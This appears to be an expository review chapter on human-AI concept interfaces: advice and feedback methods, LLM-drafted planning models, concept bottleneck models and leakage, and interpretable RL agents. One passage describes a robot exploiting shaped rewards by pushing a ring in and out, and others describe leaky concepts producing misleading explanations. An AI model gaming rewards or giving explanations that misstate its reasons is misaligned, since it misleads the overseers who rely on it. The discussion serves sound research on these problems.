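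Some preferences are easier to state than to convey through choices between behaviours. Suppose the system has 32 concepts, and the person wants one of them to be true or one to be false. That gives 64 possibilities, or literals. If all are equally likely, identifying the preferred one takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. A choice between two behaviours supplies at most one bit, so the person has to make at least six choices without error. The person could convey the same preference in one statement, such as "stay off the rope".

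Six choices are enough only if every pair of behaviours splits the remaining possibilities in half. If each answer ruled out only a quarter of them, it would take 15 choices. If the person picked the wrong behaviour 10% of the time, each answer would provide at most 0.53 bits of information, and it would take about 11 choices even with perfectly chosen pairs. A preference about two concepts at once has 1,984 possible forms and needs at least 11 error-free choices, but stating it takes only a few more words.

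These figures depend on the system already having the right concept and grounding it as the person does. They also leave out how strong the person's preference is, which repeated comparisons can help reveal.

Comparisons work better than statements when the preference isn't on any list of literals. Most people can see which of two robots walks more naturally, or which hands over a cup less abruptly, without being able to explain the difference. No statement, however long, would fully convey such a preference, but each choice still provides some information.

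In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) propose asking people which of two answers they prefer and why. A teacher might choose one explanation of a scientific idea because its vocabulary suits a class of 12-year-olds. The system can use this reason to learn which of the many differences between the two answers mattered. Dix and colleagues think the main difficulty is getting such free text into the learning process, and they offer starting points rather than a tested solution.

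### Object labels that become image regions

EXPAND also adds a reason to a simple judgement, but the trainer only has to name objects. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for agents that learn from images. A trainer watches a recording of the agent, marks actions as good or bad, and indicates which objects mattered. In a driving game, software highlights all the cars and lanes, and the trainer deselects the irrelevant ones.

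EXPAND then makes several copies of each image with everything except the chosen objects blurred. It trains the network to give the same action values for the blurred copies as for the original, which teaches it to ignore whatever was blurred. Greydanus and colleagues had a different purpose for blurring parts of the screen, which was to find out what a network responds to. EXPAND also applies the trainer's judgement of an action to both the original and the copies. If the trainer marks an action as good and the network gives it a value of 2 but gives another action 3, the penalty is 1, the difference between them. If the trainer marks the network's highest-valued action as bad, the penalty pushes its value below the next highest.

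In most of the experiments, a program acted as the trainer. It took its judgements from an agent that had already learned the game, and it picked out the objects using hand-written rules. On the game Pong and a simple taxi task, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with 35% less experience than methods that used only "good" and "bad" judgements. On the driving game, it needed 80,000 steps to reach a score that took a rival method 120,000. On the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same learner without the object labels. Each result is an average over only five runs.

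Guan and colleagues tested human trainers only on the driving game, with three runs per method. In 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,026 judgements with object labels, about 16% fewer than the 2,405 they gave without them, but the agents still learned considerably better with the labels. This is good evidence that naming objects takes little extra time, at least where software can already detect them.

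The advice gives the agent little information. A trainer who selects the skull tells the agent that the skull matters, but not that it is dangerous. The agent has to learn about the danger from the judgements and from the game.

### Reading a demonstration through symbols

Advice in symbols can also help a robot interpret a demonstration that contains no symbols. *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Zha, Guan and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a person steering a robot to push a ring into a blue area on one side and a block into a yellow area on the other. The demonstration doesn't show whether the person cares about the colours or the places.

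Their system, SERLfD, starts with a list of facts that might matter, such as *ring-at-blue* and *ring-at-L1*, where L1 is one of the two places. Engineers supply the list and a classifier for each fact. A network then compares successful and failed attempts to learn how much weight to give each fact in the current state. The colours of the two areas change at random between attempts, so a robot that relies on place will sometimes fail, and the weights shift towards colour.

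The system can then use the weights to compute an extra reward for the robot. It counts each fact as 1 if true and −1 if false, multiplies that value by the fact's weight, and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for *ring-at-blue* and 0.1 for *ring-at-L1*. A ring in L1 when L1 is yellow scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, while a ring in the other area when that area is blue scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Alternatively, the system can give the robot the weights as additional input.

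Zha and colleagues report that SERLfD made training more stable and improved performance compared with learning from demonstrations alone. The robot needed a reward for completing the task as well as the demonstration, because it couldn't otherwise distinguish success from failure. The demonstrator didn't have to state anything, but the engineers' list determined which interpretations of the demonstration the robot could use.

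### Correcting a planning model drafted by a language model

EXPAND and SERLfD both depend on engineers to provide detectors or classifiers in advance. Language models have made it easier to write the symbolic model, another part of the preparation. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, draft planning models in PDDL from short descriptions of what a robot can do.

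GPT-4 wrote the preconditions and effects of one action at a time. Whenever it introduced a new fact, it also had to describe the fact in English, and the fact was added to a list for use in later actions. After the last action, the whole process ran again with the complete list. The second run helped because GPT-4 might not include the fact that a cupboard can be shut until it has written the action for opening one.

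A standard checking program then found syntax errors, and people looked for factual errors in an English translation of the model. GPT-4 turned their comments into changes to the PDDL. Suppose the draft lets a one-armed robot open a microwave while holding a plate. A person can point out that the robot needs an empty hand, and GPT-4 adds the precondition *hand-empty* to the action. From then on, the planner will always have the robot put the plate down before opening the microwave.

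The drafts covered 41 actions, with over 400 conditions and effects, across a household task and two standard planning problems. Guan and colleagues report that GPT-4 corrected all the errors after receiving feedback, and that a planner using the corrected models solved 48 difficult tasks. They chose this design partly because language models were then poor at planning directly. That reason has weakened as language models have improved, but people still save effort by correcting a planning model once instead of checking every plan.

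The planner guarantees that a plan is correct according to the model, so people still have to find the mistakes in the model. A missing precondition is hard to spot because every line that is there may be true. The translation can also hide a mistake. If GPT-4 writes the wrong condition in PDDL but describes the intended one in English, the reader will approve a model that doesn't match what they read.

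### Where advice goes wrong

A system can misread advice because it grounds a word badly. In the reward machine above, one false alarm from the *skull* classifier ends the attempt. If the classifier raises a false alarm on 0.3% of steps, independently each time, 26% of 100-step attempts will fail even though the character never touched the skull. The agent may then learn to avoid whatever sets off the classifier. A person may also use a concept that the system lacks. People can correct a misread concept inside the model only if the model has an identifiable place for it.

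Other advice is right only in some situations. "Never touch the skull" is sensible in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge but unnecessary once the character has a sword. Dix and colleagues give the example of an employer who might choose one candidate because they have a doctorate and many publications, and another because they have industrial experience and large grants. Each reason applies only to similar candidates. A system that turned the first reason into a general rule would reject the second candidate.

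Advice can also conflict with the agent's other rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues need to know roughly how large those rewards are to scale the bolt's reward to match. If each brick in Breakout earned 10 points and clearing the columns in order earned 1, the agent would gain little by following the order. Guan and colleagues may have found a similar conflict when they compared EXPAND with a method that penalized the agent whenever its attention differed from the trainer's. That agent failed to learn any of the five games, possibly because matching the trainer's attention interfered with earning rewards.

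Extra rewards meant to help can even replace the task. If a robot earns a point each time it pushes the ring into the blue area, it can push the ring in and out for ever. Zha and colleagues cite a known remedy, which is to reward only the change in some score Φ. When later rewards aren't discounted, the new reward is

*r* + Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

If Φ is 1 when the ring is in the blue area and 0 otherwise, pushing it in earns 1 and pushing it out loses 1, so pushing it in and back out earns nothing overall.

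Finally, the agent may be unable to do what the person asks. De Giacomo and colleagues don't guarantee that an agent will obey a bolt during or after training, because advisers can write any formula they like, including ones the agent can't satisfy. An agent that learns by trial can't easily distinguish an impossible instruction from a difficult one, because both produce a long run of failures. A planner with a complete symbolic model can sometimes prove that no plan satisfies the instruction, so the person knows to change it.

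### Reporting back what the system understood

People can correct many of these failures if they notice them early. The simplest check is for the system to restate the advice before training. It could present the reward machine's table in plain English, and a person might notice that touching the skull carries no penalty beyond the lost reward. The English versions of GPT-4's planning models serve the same purpose. SERLfD's weights could too, if the robot turned them into a question such as "Does the colour matter, or the place?"

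Restating the advice shows how the system interpreted it, but not what the agent later learned. The party robot could repeat the rule about alcohol correctly and still have learned only which table to avoid. Someone has to watch the agent in new situations, such as with the guests in different seats, to find this out.

*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) describes a robot that shows its teachers what it has learned. People taught it a navigation task by demonstration, and it then showed them examples of its learned routes, both successful and unsuccessful. In a study with 26 participants, this feedback improved the robot's performance, made teaching more efficient and helped people understand the robot. The unsuccessful examples are important because a teacher who saw only successes wouldn't know what to correct.

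A system can also check whether a person's advice is consistent. Dix and colleagues describe one called FRANK, which responds when a person's new label seems to contradict an earlier one. It shows the person the earlier, very similar case and prompts them to reconsider. They can then withdraw the new label or change the old one. Dix and colleagues suggest also letting people defend the new label by naming a property that distinguishes the two cases. The system would then have to learn a rule that uses that property, and could look for a third case that tests the person's reason.

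## Systems whose decisions pass through human concepts

*Bridging the Gap* explains an existing agent in terms of concepts that the agent itself may not use. Designers can instead build such concepts into a system, so that it first estimates whether each one is present and then computes its output from those estimates.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches on photographs of birds. They trained linear classifiers to find attributes such as wing colour inside an ordinary network, and the classifiers got about 9% of the attributes wrong. Networks with the attributes built in got about 3% wrong. Even with better classifiers, the two approaches would still differ, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Someone who finds wing colour in an ordinary network also still doesn't know how to change that concept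 without affecting others.

### From input to concepts to output

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part, *g*, turns the input *x* into a list of concept scores, and the other, *f*, turns the scores into the output:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

Koh and colleagues studied two tasks. In the first, the input *x* is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical ratings, such as how narrow the joint space is, and the output is a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis. In the second, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes of a bird, and the output is one of 200 species. The training data must include the correct concept values as well as the correct outputs, but the trained model takes only the image as input.

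There are three ways to train the parts:

- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the concepts from images, and *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concept values. In use, *f* receives *g*'s estimates instead.
- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s estimates, so it can adjust to *g*'s typical mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by reducing the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets the network bend the concepts if that improves its answers.

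| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Even these figures make the bottleneck look somewhat better than it is, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, whatever the individual photograph showed.

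Using concepts can also make a model rely less on irrelevant parts of a picture. In another test, each bird species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a simple bottleneck model refers a patient to a specialist whenever this score is above zero:

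score = 2*a* − *b* − 0.5,

where *a* is the model's score for "bone spur" and *b* its score for "normal joint space". For one x-ray, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, so the score is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the model makes no referral. A radiologist sees a bone spur that the model has missed and changes *a* to 1. The score becomes 2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.4, and the decision flips.

The correction takes effect immediately, without retraining, but only for this patient. The radiologist can also use the formula to find how high the model's confidence in the bone spur would have had to be to change the decision. With *b* at 0.1, the decision flips once *a* passes 0.3.

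Koh and colleagues tested corrections by having a program replace the model's estimates with the true values. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This shows what accurate corrections can achieve, but nobody tested whether radiologists working with the model would make them.

How the model was trained also affects how well corrections work. Independent training gave the lowest error once the program had corrected all ten concepts, because *f* had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse after corrections. Its scores did not match the concepts closely, so *f* had not learned to use the true values.

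### Leakage

Concept scores are usually numbers, and a number can carry more information than its label suggests. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Suppose a score above 0.5 counts as "young", and the network gives young people 0.9 when the team's name is in the picture and 0.6 when it isn't. These age judgements would all be correct, so a check of concept accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem. But *f* could use the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 to identify men. The model's explanation would then cite the person's youth when the team's name had made the difference. A user who corrected "young" to 1 would also unknowingly give *f* the signal that the name was there.

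The extra information can be about the answer, as here, or about another concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts designs with a side channel as leaky, because the side channel carries information from the input to the output without passing through the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had considered adding one to make up for an incomplete list of concepts, but warned that people could then no longer cleanly correct a single concept, because the side channel might also carry information about it.

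One way to detect leakage is to compare the model with another that receives the true concept values. If the model's own concept scores lead to better answers than the true values do, the scores must contain extra information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes this test on models with only one concept each. The jointly trained model had learned more about the answer than the concept provides, while the independent and sequential models did about as well as the one given the true values.

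Researchers can also keep only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the task and check whether the model still answers correctly. Another warning sign is when correcting the model's concepts does not improve its answers. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), standard bottleneck models classified one set of images accurately but did not benefit from corrections, which the paper attributes to severe leakage.

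Low leakage alone doesn't show that the concepts determine the output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more information the concept scores carry about the answer than the true concept values do. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a design called ECBM scored only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so extra information in its concept scores would not have helped it predict the answer.

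The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before *f* receives it. In the example above, 0.6 and 0.9 would both become 1, and the team's name would be lost. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), rounding prevents leakage but makes predictions less accurate. Independent training also helps, because *g* is then not rewarded for adding information about the answer to its scores. Some of the joint model's advantage on birds may therefore have come from leakage.

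*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training goal. A good concept score should contain all the information about its concept and nothing else. Standard training encourages the score to contain this information but does not require it to exclude other information.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong object

A system can also use a correctly labelled concept that it shouldn't rely on. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in Pong.

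Their agents use an object detector to list the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, and a decision tree (a branching series of questions) selects an action. In Pong, the tree showed that the agent moved according to the vertical distance between its paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

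This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball. The heights of the paddle and ball had a correlation of 0.996, so an agent could play well by watching either. To check which the agents depended on, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle while it kept playing. The scores of their agent and of ordinary networks trained on the same game fell to the level of random play.

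Saliency maps for the ordinary networks had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect if the agent played sensibly.

Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It averaged 17.5 points, about the same as before (17.2), and could now play when the opponent was invisible. Unlike the radiologist's correction, this one changes what the agent can use in every decision and requires retraining. One could also hide the opponent's paddle from an ordinary network, much as EXPAND blurs irrelevant objects, but only after suspecting that the network relied on it.

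The agents got nearly perfect information about objects from the console's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, performance dropped noticeably in only one of nine games. That test used agents with a small neural network in place of the tree, so it doesn't show how much such errors would affect the trees.

They also report that their agents did at least as well as ordinary networks on all nine games, but their detailed results are less uniform. On Boxing, the agent with pruned concepts scored 69, compared with 90 for the ordinary network and 97 for the unpruned agent. On Skiing and Kangaroo, the guided agents received extra rewards that the ordinary networks didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

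### Policies as decision trees and short programs

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In Skiing, where the player steers between pairs of flags, the tree of Delfosse and colleagues includes the rule "go right if the distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels". A complete policy might look like this, with the other two lines invented for illustration:

1. If the distance to the left flag is more than 15, go right.
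2. Otherwise, if the distance is less than −30, go left.
3. Otherwise, go straight.

Distances to the right are positive. If the skier is at position 60 and the left flag is at 80, the distance is 20, so the first line applies and the skier goes right. That line explains the decision, and someone who thinks the skier turns too late can change the 15 to a 10. These three lines are both a short program and a decision tree. Programs in general can do more, such as storing a value for later or repeating a step.

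Such a policy is hard to learn directly by trial and error. A small change to a threshold usually has no effect, so the agent gets little indication of which way to adjust it. Delfosse and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the relations and then fitted a tree to imitate it. The tree plays the game, so any differences between it and the network don't make the explanation wrong. If the network played and the tree only explained its moves, the tree would be another after-the-fact approximation.

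A tree can be compact only if it has suitable concepts. Each test in these trees compares one number with a threshold. If the tree is given the distance between the skier and the flag, it needs only one test. If it is given only their positions, it needs a series of tests, such as whether the skier is left of 60 and the flag right of 75, then whether the skier is left of 70 and the flag right of 85. Removing relations such as this distance made the tree-based agents worse on six of the nine games. It significantly affected the neural network versions on only one game, since a network can compute the relations from the positions.

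Large trees are also hard to read as a whole. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on the path to every action can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings. A user could still follow the ten answers behind one decision, but would struggle to predict what the agent will do in general.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Large language models are a harder case because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about, but classifying texts is more manageable. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a layer of named concepts to RoBERTa, a fairly small pretrained language model. They used ChatGPT to generate between 208 and 476 concepts for each task, and another program to score every training text by its similarity to each concept.

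| Task | Concepts, original scores | Concepts, adjusted scores | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Using concepts lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point with adjusted scores, and by 0.9 to 5 points without the adjustment. But the adjustment uses the right answers. ChatGPT proposed concepts separately for each class, and the adjustment sets a concept's score to zero in every training text from another class. If "weak plot" is a concept for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the plot gets a score of zero for it. The model then learns to give "weak plot" a high score only when the review as a whole is negative. Sun and colleagues treat the adjustment as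 correcting mistaken scores, which it sometimes does, but it also puts information about the right answer into the concept scores.

Guide Labs, a company, has built concepts into a model that writes text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has over 33,000 named concepts and a much larger number of unnamed ones that it forms in training. Its score for each possible next piece of text is a sum of three parts:

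score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual,

where the residual is whatever the concepts leave out.

The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and found that the layer reduced performance slightly. They say this reduction does not grow with scale.

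They also report that concepts contribute a larger share of the output as models grow. This share includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contribute 0.5 to a score, unnamed ones 4 and the residual 0.5, then 90% of the score comes from concepts, but only 10% comes from named ones.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing concept scores in Steerling-8B could correct its mistakes. The researchers gave the model descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent attention. Among the cases written by a physician, it detected 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard and overrode their scores.

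In the main result, overriding hazard concepts fixed 17 missed hazards and broke 25 correct detections. Overriding random concepts fixed 26 and broke 29, and the difference was not statistically significant. Oddly, the 17 fixes came from setting the hazard concepts to zero, which should have made the model less likely to report a hazard.

Chance may explain many of these changes. Over 99.9% of the model's concept scores were already below 0.01, so setting 20 of them to zero would usually alter little. Yet 42 of the 132 answers changed. The model's baseline answers involved random sampling, so some might have changed on a second attempt anyway.

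This is a poor result for concept correction, but not a decisive one. Steerling-8B could barely do the task before any correction, since it flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of harmless cases. Its concepts cover text in general and may not include the ones a triage nurse would use. The researchers also selected concepts statistically, whereas a radiologist who corrects "bone spur" knows which score is wrong. They did not test Madsen and colleagues' method, which adds a concept's direction to the network's internal state at many layers. That method pushes the text towards or away from a topic, which is different from correcting a mistaken judgement.

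Basu and colleagues had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. They calculated the difference between its internal states for detected and missed hazards, then added that difference to its internal states while it wrote. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but disrupted 4 of 65 correct detections. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but Steerling-8B's built-in concepts didn't make it easy to correct.

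### How much fidelity the design guarantees

In the arthritis example, the model's explanation would be that the bone-spur score contributed 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the total. This is exactly true because the model computed its output that way. Methods that explain a model's output after the fact generally can't provide an explanation this exact.

The guarantee covers only the score, however, so the name attached to it may be inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a leaky concept called "sports" that also encodes information about gender. An explanation citing "sports" would match the model's calculation but mislead readers about the reason for its decision.

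Steerling-8B also restricts its network less than the word "bottleneck" implies. If *h* is the network's internal state, *k* the named part and *u* the unnamed part, the residual is *h* − *k* − *u*. The final step receives

*k* + *u* + (*h* − *k* − *u*) = *h*,

which is everything the network computed. Training discourages the network from relying on the residual but doesn't prevent it. A correction to *k* works only if the residual stays as it was, because recomputing it would cancel the correction exactly. In the original design of Koh and colleagues, by contrast, the image can affect the answer only through the concept scores.

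Even there, the explanation covers only how the concept scores lead to the decision. The radiologist can't learn from it why the model gave "bone spur" 0.2, and the network that produced this score is as hard to interpret as any other.

People have to test whether a score means what its label suggests. In a sense, the Pong agent passed such a test, because its tree implied that it would play badly without the opponent's paddle, and it did. For the x-ray model, one could digitally remove a bone spur from an image and check whether the "bone spur" score falls while the others stay about the same.

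## Where the shared vocabulary comes from and what to do when it falls short

The x-ray model could use ten concepts that radiologists already had. Most tasks have no such list, so someone has to collect the concepts and link each one to the situations it applies to. Even then, the list will usually be incomplete.

### Collecting concepts

Kambhampati and colleagues expect everyday concepts to come from existing tools, such as software that lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them. For specialised tasks, they suggest asking users and developers for the concepts, or searching documents about the field. They also propose shared databases, so that many systems can use a concept once somebody has collected it.

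In Sreedharan and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, students listed concepts that seemed relevant to particular actions, such as pushing the box. Six people supplied 25 different concepts for the version with a switch, and seven supplied 38 for the version with pink cells that carry a penalty.

The researchers edited these answers a good deal. They merged descriptions of the same thing, skipped answers that gave a strategy instead of a concept, and removed two concepts per game because they couldn't make sense of them. They then wrote scripts to find examples of each remaining concept, and trained classifiers only for concepts with more than ten examples. This rule drops rare concepts, although a rare condition may be what explains a failure.

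A survey this small can also miss something important. In the switch game, four people answered questions about pushing. If each independently had a 50% chance of mentioning the switch, all four would omit it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). In the pink-cell game, only one person answered questions about moving.

Hess and Paz (2017), in *Defining a Lingua Franca to Open the Black Box*, built a vocabulary without training classifiers. Their program recommends science projects to schoolchildren who have answered 26 questions about their interests. It stores each of about 1,200 projects as 78 numbers, one for each possible answer, which mean little to a person. People do understand the projects themselves, so Hess and Paz defined over 2,000 terms as sets of projects. "Aeronautical engineer", for example, stands for every project that involves such an engineer's work. The program can rank the term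 for a student by pooling the records of those projects.

To check that the terms were meaningful, they compared two rankings of careers, one based on the terms and the other on the program's separate records of students' interest. For 1,000 typical users, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Hess and Paz consider this strong given the limited records and the many parts of a job that no project covers. The method needs an existing set of items that both the people and the system can identify.

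### Linking words to situations

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find only more unfamiliar signs in each definition, and would never learn what any of them stands for. A program that only manipulates symbols by rules is in a similar position. Harnad proposed tying some basic symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses and building other symbols from those. A program that could recognise horses and stripes could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse.

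Harnad's problem is how a symbol can mean anything to the machine itself. A symbolic interface raises the narrower problem of getting the machine to use words as the user does. A classifier can respond consistently to something real and still use a word differently from the user.

The pink cell that could mislead a user about the Sokoban switch could also mislead a classifier. A classifier for *switch-on* might learn to detect pink and be right on every test image from the game. But if a new version made the switch blue when on, the classifier would miss it, while the student who suggested the concept would presumably still call it on.

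A classifier can also draw the boundary of a concept in the wrong place. A person might call a skull "on the left" only when it is close enough to touch, while the classifier also counts skulls a little further away. If such borderline cases make up 0.5% of the test images, the classifier can get all of them wrong and still score 99.5%. Yet the agent may have to decide whether to jump in these very cases.

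Kambhampati and colleagues think that labels from crowd workers are enough for everyday words, since people mostly agree on how to use them, and that only specialised terms need examples from the user. In the Sokoban experiments, the researchers' scripts chose the examples, so the classifiers' 99% accuracy measures how often they agreed with the researchers' interpretation of a student's phrase.

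### Noticing that a concept is missing

The precondition search in *Bridging the Gap* signals a missing concept when it rules out every concept on the user's list. A classifier error can cause a false signal, and the system then asks the user for a concept it already has.

The signal can also fail to appear. Suppose the true precondition isn't on the list, and five irrelevant candidates are each true in 95% of states, independently of one another. After 50 successful samples, each has a 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% chance of surviving, so at least one will survive about a third of the time. The system would then present it as the explanation, with a confidence of 0.93 by the simplified formula given earlier. Doubling the number of samples would cut the risk to about 3%, but even unlimited samples wouldn't eliminate a concept that always accompanies the missing one.

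Gaps are harder to notice when a system uses its concepts to interpret a demonstration or some other non-symbolic input. An unknown word in a person's advice reveals a gap, but a demonstration has no words. Suppose someone shows a robot three times where to put a cup, always on the left of the table, because a toddler can't reach that side. The robot's list contains *on-left* but nothing about toddlers. *On-left* fits all three demonstrations, so the robot has no reason to look further. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system may settle on a wrong hypothesis in this way because it can express that hypothesis in concepts it already has.

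They suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about such hypotheses. For instance, the robot could start with a probability of 90% for *on-left* and 10% for some unknown reason it has no concept for. If the unknown reason would put the cup on the left half the time, its probability falls to about 1.4% after three demonstrations with the cup on the left. When the toddler moves and the person puts the cup on the right, *on-left* no longer fits, and the robot should conclude that it lacks the relevant concept. A robot that had started with 100% for *on-left* could only treat the new demonstration as a mistake.

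### Acquiring the concept

When the system detects that a concept is missing from the shared vocabulary, it can help the user name it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes showing the user one state where the action failed and one where it worked, then asking for a concept that is absent from the first and present in the second. If that concept is absent from another state where the action worked, the system asks for one that is present in all of the successful states. This can help users who know the relevant concept but forgot to list it. The book reports no sufficiently general method for teaching the concept to users who don't know it.

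A newly named concept still needs a classifier. In *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) present PRESCA, a system that learns a concept so that a user can state a preference with it. They tested it in a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where an agent has to deliver a ladder. The agent can make one from planks or fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no *in-storage-area* concept.

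To learn a new concept, such as whether the agent is in the storage area, PRESCA has the user specify how it relates to a concept the system already has. Without this relation, the user would have to label random states, and if the agent were in the storage area in only 2% of them, finding 100 positive examples would take about 5,000 questions. The agent can pick up the broken ladder only inside the storage area, so whenever *has-broken-ladder* changes from false to true, the agent must have been there just before. PRESCA starts short random walks from those moments, because the agent will probably still be in the storage area a few steps later, and the user labels the states along the way. For negative examples, PRESCA uses random states, since the agent is somewhere else in most of them.

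Collecting 100 positive and 200 negative examples this way took 303 questions. When the known concept was less closely related, such as having a working ladder, PRESCA needed about 380 questions and also asked the user to draw boxes on 15 or 30 pictures. It then penalized the agent 2 points whenever the new classifier detected it in the storage area. The trained agent delivered the ladder and stayed out of the storage area on all ten maps. Without the penalty, the agent always went in, because the researchers had added a bonus for picking up the broken ladder.

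The "user" in these tests was a program that answered every question correctly, so the tests don't show how people would cope with 300 questions, which is a lot of work for one simple preference. Soni and colleagues argue that comparing pairs of behaviours would need much more feedback, but they didn't test this.

They answer that later users can reuse the concept without training it again. This assumes that those users mean the same thing by it. If the first user counts the doorway as part of the storage area and the second doesn't, the second will get an agent that avoids the doorway for no reason they can see. Sharing one trained concept among users therefore conflicts to some extent with fitting it to each of them.

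### Repairing disagreements about meaning

Kambhampati and colleagues use the term "vocabulary reconciliation" for adding concepts to the system, teaching concepts to the user and correcting differences in how the two apply a word. They see it as a new dimension of model reconciliation. Without it, the search robot's explanation that rubble blocks the corridor could mislead the operator. The robot may mean only that its wheels can't get through. If the operator thinks it means that nobody can climb over the rubble, the operator will accept the robot's route but form a false belief about the building.

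Kambhampati and colleagues don't give a procedure for finding such differences. A system could ask the user about cases close to the classifier's boundary, where disagreement is most likely. PRESCA's random walks may produce some of these cases by chance, since a walk that starts inside the storage area will sometimes cross its edge.

What people mean by a word can also change during a conversation. *What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 36 people who discussed word meanings with chatbots. In one scripted conversation, participants had to suggest a "good" activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The chatbot first linked "good" to "thrilling", then pointed out that the friend was a keen amateur baker and that a local bakery was offering a sourdough class.

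Participants changed their definitions in response to the chatbots' suggestions, particularly when social context came up. The script encouraged this by leading them to accept one definition and then introducing a conflict with it. Still, the result suggests that a word like "good" has no settled meaning for a classifier to learn in advance. It also means that a system could end a disagreement by changing the user's mind, without finding out what the user originally wanted. Neither problem is likely to matter much for a concept like *skull-on-left*.

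### Concepts that people lack

Sometimes a machine has a useful concept that people lack. Hewitt and colleagues cite AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. Some general pattern on the board may have led to the move, but nobody has yet worked out what it was.

Research on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, began with concepts that people already had. Thomas McGrath and others analysed its chess knowledge in 2021, and Kambhampati and colleagues saw this as a first step towards machines that teach people new concepts. According to Hewitt and colleagues, this line of work found representations of human ideas, such as king safety, inside AlphaZero. But researchers have to name a concept before they can search for it with this method, so they can't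 use it to find concepts that people lack.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for those concepts in AlphaZero. The four grandmasters they taught, all world champions, became better at solving chess positions that illustrate the concepts. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge people don't yet have, but that people can learn it.

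Hewitt and colleagues relate the choice of champions to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. AlphaZero's ideas are more likely to fall within that zone for a champion than for a club player. Because the positions are a raw signal, someone can learn from them to find the right move without being able to say what the moves have in common, so the players' improvement doesn't show that they could discuss the concept.

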